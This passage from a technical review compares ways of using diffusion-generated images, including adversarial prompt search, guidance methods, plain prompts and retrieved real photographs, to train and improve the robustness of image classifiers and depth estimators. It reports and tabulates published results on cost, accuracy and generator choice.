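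Deliberate practice, a 2025 successor by the same group, generates pictures while the classifier is training. When the classifier stops improving, the method generates new pictures on which its current predictions are uncertain and adds them to the training set. The group reports better ImageNet accuracy with several times fewer generated pictures than earlier methods needed. In the depth experiments, by contrast, eight rounds of prompt search did no better than one. The results are compatible because deliberate practice trains a classifier from scratch on generated pictures, and such a classifier changes far more than a U-Net that has already finished its main training.

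### Changing a word's vector, or the generator itself

*SD-NAE* describes the method most similar to the prompt search. It optimises the vector for the class name in Stable Diffusion's prompt until the classifier gets the image wrong. The method succeeded much less often when it changed the text encoder's output or the image's latent instead. This gives some independent support to the design of Yeo and colleagues, who also optimise vectors before they enter the text encoder. But the class name tells the generator what to draw, so changing its vector seems more likely to make the label wrong than changing the description of the surroundings.

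Another option is to train a generator on failures. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) describes a new diffusion model trained on images that already fool a classifier. The model then produces more such images by ordinary denoising, without any gradient from the classifier. When only some of the training images fooled the classifier, the generated images lowered its accuracy in direct proportion to the share that did. Generating each image takes no more compute than usual, but someone first has to collect the failures and train the generator. Because the training images are adversarially perturbed, the model may learn to reproduce fine patterns instead of difficult scenes.

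### Which method suits which job

| Method | What the search changes | Needs the model's gradients | A person can read the result | Reuse | Effect of training on the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts | prompt embedding | yes | no | thousands of pictures per prompt | U-Net error on Common Corruptions down 12% to 15% |
| RiskyDiff | image embedding and latent | yes | no | none for the guidance | up 1 to 7 points on new styles or surroundings |
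| AdvDiffuser | half-finished picture | yes | no | none | some robustness to unseen attacks, clean accuracy down 13 to 34 points |
| Failure directions | caption | no | yes | any number of pictures per caption | higher accuracy on the hard group |
| PromptAttack | combination of words | no | yes | any number of pictures per prompt | diagnosis only |
| Entropy guidance | half-finished picture | yes | no | none | better accuracy from fewer pictures |

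Whether a prompt search or guidance takes less computation depends on how many pictures the engineer needs. The search for the 32 depth prompts took 16 GPU-hours, after which each picture took the same computation as an ordinary one. RiskyDiff takes about 9 seconds per picture on an older graphics card, so 7,200 pictures would take 18 hours and 80,000 would take 200. If guidance adds 5 seconds to each picture's normal generation time, the prompt search takes less computation overall after about 11,500 pictures. This estimate is rough because the two teams used different hardware and generators. For the small classification datasets, guidance would probably have taken much less computation, since the prompt search there generated far more pictures than it supplied for training.

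Fewer of these methods suit a depth estimator. Guidance during denoising works with any loss that has a gradient, including the U-Net's, but RiskyDiff's conformity score compares a picture with the name of a class, so a score for "room" would stay high even if the generator moved a wall by a metre. The method would still need ControlNet or something like it, and the guidance could pull the image away from the depth map at every denoising step. Failure directions could work if someone first decided how large an error counts as a failure. Their captions would probably describe lighting or furniture well enough, but there might be no caption that fits a weakness to a particular texture.

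## Would simpler or real images do as well for the same cost?

Training on the adversarial pictures made the U-Net more robust than training without extra data, but that doesn't show the prompt search was the best use of 16 GPU-hours. An engineer could instead have spent that time generating ordinary pictures or looking for real photographs.

A fair test would compare the methods twice, first with the same number of pictures each, to measure how useful each picture is, and then with the same GPU time each, including any search, to measure how useful the whole procedure is. Both comparisons should use the same labels and training routine for every method, and several random seeds. The alternatives tested should include pictures from plain prompts, the highest-loss pictures from a large random batch, style augmentation (which did at least as well on Common Corruptions) and real photographs.

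Yeo and colleagues compared adversarial prompts with the prompt "room" and with random vectors, but didn't give these controls the 16 GPU-hours that the search used. Li and colleagues needed 7.7 GPU-hours to generate 50,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5. At that rate, 16 GPU-hours would produce about 100,000 pictures, more than the whole adversarial training set. This estimate is rough, and the true figure could be quite different, because Li and colleagues used another graphics card and other settings.

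On Common Corruptions, 100,000 more pictures of "room" probably wouldn't replace the search, because the original ones didn't help at all. On 3D Common Corruptions, the search beat random vectors by only 0.09, and more pictures from random vectors might close that gap.

### How much the generator matters

Yeo and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022. *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, published in February 2026, reports that newer generators make worse training data when the prompts are simple. Its experiment covered thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025. For each one, the team generated 500 pictures of each of 200 ImageNet classes, using only the class name as the prompt, and trained a ResNet-50 on these pictures alone. The table gives the percentage accuracy of some of these classifiers.

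| Training pictures | Year | On real photographs | On new pictures from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | | 73.0 | |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 |

The decline isn't smooth, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 did best of all thirteen models. The last column shows that poor training isn't the explanation. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures recognised new pictures from that model almost perfectly but did poorly on photographs.

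To find the cause, the team trained some classifiers on depth maps, which remove colour and texture, and others on patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which remove the overall shape. The gap between generated and real pictures was much smaller for depth maps than for patches, and it was smaller for blurred pictures than for pictures reduced to their fine detail. The generators therefore get shapes mostly right but textures wrong.

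Some fine detail is lost even without denoising. The team passed real photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5's compression into a latent and back, then trained on the results. Ordinary accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%, but accuracy using fine detail alone fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. No prompt can avoid this loss, because every picture from the generator passes through the same decoder.

The other cause is a lack of variety. Given only a class name, newer generators tend to produce one polished kind of picture, often with the object in the centre and a plain or blurred background. The team measured *coverage*, the share of real photographs that have at least one generated picture close to them in CLIP's space. Coverage and accuracy both rose when the prompts were two- or three-sentence captions of real photographs, because the captions specified the surroundings that the generators would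 otherwise fill in the same way each time. Textures hardly improved. The captions also required a real photograph for each generated picture, which an engineer short of photographs doesn't have.

Yeo and colleagues made 2,500 pictures from each depth prompt. If a newer generator gives less variety per prompt, the engineer needs more adversarial prompts, and each one requires its own search, so using the newer generator could take more computation. But a prompt embedding can specify far more than a class name, so with a newer generator, a search might produce more useful images than the plain prompt "room" does. The search would then have a larger advantage over the plain prompt, partly because the plain prompt had become worse.

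The generator matters less when each picture starts from a real photograph. Li and colleagues used SDEdit at a strength of 0.9 to generate pictures this way, then trained on the real and generated pictures together. On Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects, accuracy was 65.4% with both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and version 3.5 at its preferred resolution. On bird species, the newer generators were much worse. With one of the best methods and five photographs per species, accuracy fell from 63.0% with version 1.5 to 46.1% with version 3.5. The pictures from version 3.5 were sharper but lost some of the markings that distinguish the species.

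These results are mildly encouraging for depth estimation, because it relies more on layout than on fine details such as a bird's markings, and ControlNet takes the layout from a real room.

### Seven methods under one protocol

Li and colleagues' March 2026 evaluation mainly compared seven ways of augmenting small datasets with a diffusion model. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 throughout, made five pictures per photograph, and kept the data and the classifier's training the same within each task.

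Real Guidance, the simplest of the seven, uses SDEdit with a prompt like "a photo of cat". GIF also adjusts the starting noise, using CLIP to keep the class recognisable while making the pictures more varied. Diff-Mix fine-tunes the generator on the dataset, then replaces the object in one photograph with an object from another class, keeping the background. The numbers are accuracies in per cent, and the bird column averages tests with one, five and ten photographs per species.

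| Added pictures | Caltech-101 | ImageNet-100 | Bird species | Blood cells, 5 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 65.3 | 46.1 | 60.0 |
| Real Guidance | 67.2 | 76.8 | 46.7 | 70.7 |
| GIF | 76.1 | 78.6 | 45.7 | 66.6 |
| Diff-Mix | 75.8 | 78.3 | 53.7 | 58.0 |

No method was best on every dataset. On ImageNet-100, Real Guidance achieved 87% of GIF's gain without optimising anything. On bird species it gave almost no gain, but fine-tuning the generator improved the classifier. On 810 species of animals, plants and fungi, all four methods tested made the classifier worse.

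Some results suggest that generated images can help with a distribution shift. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on 20 photographs per class and tested them on sketches. Diff-Mix raised accuracy from 2.3% to 24.9%. However, their prompts named the style, so this is closer to guided prompts than to robustness against an unseen condition.

Adding generated images takes far more computation than training on the photographs alone. On ImageNet-100, the total rose from about 1 GPU-hour to 25 with Real Guidance, 28 with GIF and 29 with Diff-Mix. Cutting the denoising steps from 25 to 10 made generation about 2.5 times faster and hardly affected accuracy. This helps plain prompts more than adversarial ones, because the adversarial search already uses only five steps.

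Li and colleagues left out methods that use the classifier's errors during training because the experimental designs were too different. They write that such methods need significantly more compute, since they repeat generation and training, but they didn't measure the difference. Their comparison, the most careful in the field, therefore doesn't directly test how much feedback from the task model helps.

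Adversarial prompts should also have to beat simple ways of getting more variety without a search. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough for Effective Training Image Generation* (Chen, Zhang and Romero-Soriano, 2025) applies ordinary augmentation to a real photograph and gives the result to the generator along with a text prompt. It reports consistent gains on datasets with few photographs for some or all classes, without fine-tuning the generator.

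### How many generated pictures replace a real one?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, estimated how many generated pictures give the same accuracy as a given number of extra photographs. They trained classifiers on many mixtures of the two and fitted an equation of the form

s/n ≈ a·(bʳ − 1), with r = extra photographs / n.

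Here n is the number of photographs one already has, and s is the number of generated pictures needed. Both a and b depend on the dataset and the generator, and a also depends on n.

For CIFAR-10, with 5,000 photographs plus pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4, a is 1.67 and b is 2.93. Matching 5,000 extra photographs takes about 16,000 generated pictures, or 3.2 per photograph. Matching 10,000 takes about 63,000, or 6.3 per photograph. Because r is in the exponent, each further photograph takes more generated pictures to match than the one before.

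The number of generated pictures needed to match one photograph varies widely. On ImageNet-100, with 26,000 photographs to start and another 26,000 added, the equations give about 1.6 generated pictures per photograph for Stable Diffusion 3 with varied captions, but about 33 for a generator trained only on the original 26,000. For one set of blood cells, the equation gives a ratio below one, although the paper states that matching real data always takes more generated pictures. The equations are therefore too rough to give a general ratio.

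Li and colleagues' results for GIF on Caltech-101 support the same conclusion. Training on all the photographs gave 54.3% accuracy. Training on 40% of them plus five generated pictures for each gave 54.6%, so it took about 3.3 generated pictures to replace each missing photograph. With 20% of the photographs, accuracy reached only 49.6%, even with 20 generated pictures for each.

Neither set of ratios applies directly to unseen corruptions. Another 10,000 clean photographs might do little for a U-Net that fails on noisy images, so a generated picture that trains it to ignore texture could help it more than a photograph would.

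### Taking photographs from the generator's own training data

Stable Diffusion 1.5 learned from LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned images from the web. Instead of generating images of aeroplanes, one can search the collection for photographs of them. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*. They retrieved images whose captions contained a class name or that CLIP rated as similar to it, and generated others from varied captions written by a language model. They filtered both sets with CLIP, removed images that duplicated the test data, and fine-tuned a CLIP image encoder on each set.

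The retrieved images did at least as well as the generated ones on all five datasets. The gap was largest for types of aircraft, where the encoder started at 64.9% accuracy. Training on 139,000 generated images raised this to 68.7%, while training on the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. Matching 15,000 retrieved images took about 500,000 generated ones. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set lowered accuracy.

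Geng and colleagues cite the data processing inequality, a result from information theory which implies that a generator's pictures can't contain more information about LAION-2B than LAION-2B itself does. But the inequality doesn't determine which pictures are better for training. A generator can combine a giraffe from one photograph with snow from another, and an adversarial search adds information about the task model's errors that a search by class name doesn't use.

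Geng and colleagues also tested how much the generator's artefacts harm accuracy, by passing the retrieved photographs through SDEdit. For aircraft, any amount of noise lowered accuracy, and strengths of 0.6 or more could damage details such as the engines. For ImageNet, accuracy hardly changed until the strength reached about 0.5. Yeo and colleagues' classification pictures avoid much of this problem because they keep the animal's original pixels. Geng and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence against fully generated pictures than against photographs with repainted backgrounds.

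No study so far seems to show synthetic images beating retrieved real images in a direct comparison. *SynGallery* (2026) does report that, with 12,403 training images of either kind for recognising paintings, synthetic views of the paintings in a gallery scored 73.5, while the studio photographs used to make them scored 67.2. But the studio photographs had less varied viewpoints, and the comparison didn't include real photographs retrieved from a large collection.

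### Where retrieval may fall short

Retrieval works only if suitable photographs exist and the engineer can search them. A collection may contain few photographs of rooms full of smoke, and most companies don't publish their generators' training data. Geng and colleagues accept both points and suggest generating combinations that are missing from the training data. They didn't test this, but they cite an earlier study in which a classifier trained on generated medical images beat one trained on those retrieved from LAION. The generator in that study had first been adapted with real medical images, so the result is stronger evidence for generating images of specialised subjects than for relying on prompts alone.

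Common corruptions may not be rare enough for this argument to apply, since web photographs already include blur, sensor noise and heavy compression. Yeo and colleagues also found noise hard to generate, so retrieved photographs might do better than adversarial prompts on those corruptions. Geng and colleagues left robustness for future work, so this is also untested.

Generated pictures have a clearer advantage in depth estimation because they come with labels. A retrieved photo of a living room has no depth map, and measuring the depth requires a sensor in the room. A picture generated from a Taskonomy depth map has that map as its label, although the two may not match perfectly.

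A strong model could label the retrieved photographs instead. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* includes such a test for segmentation, in which the model SAM3 labelled both real and generated pictures. Training on the real ones gave a score of 75.2 for the overlap between predicted and labelled regions, against 49.3 for pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5. A similar approach might work for depth if a better depth estimator is available, but the engineer could then use that estimator in place of the U-Net, unless it is too slow for a small robot. Nobody seems to have compared adversarial pictures with machine-labelled photographs for depth.

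The best-tested argument for feedback is that it reduces the number of pictures needed. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) report that their feedback method, deliberate practice, did better than earlier work with 3.4 times fewer pictures on ImageNet-100 and 8 times fewer on ImageNet. Guiding the generator also took up to five times less computation than generating a large batch and keeping the most informative pictures. On two test sets of artistic renditions and sketches, their classifiers did better than classifiers trained on real photographs.

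This supports feedback in general, but not prompt searches. On iWildCam, adversarial prompts also needed fewer added pictures than ALIA's descriptions, but the search generated far more pictures than it saved. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues mainly compare their method with other generated data and with ordinary ImageNet training, so their results don't settle whether their pictures would beat retrieved photographs.

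Feedback from the task model can also guide retrieval. An engineer could run the model on retrieved photographs and keep those with the highest loss, or use CLIP to find real photographs that resemble the pictures from an adversarial prompt. High-loss photographs would again include wrong labels as well as real failures, so the photographs would need checking. But both real and generated images would then be chosen using feedback from the task model, so comparing them would show whether generating the pictures adds anything beyond knowing where the model fails.
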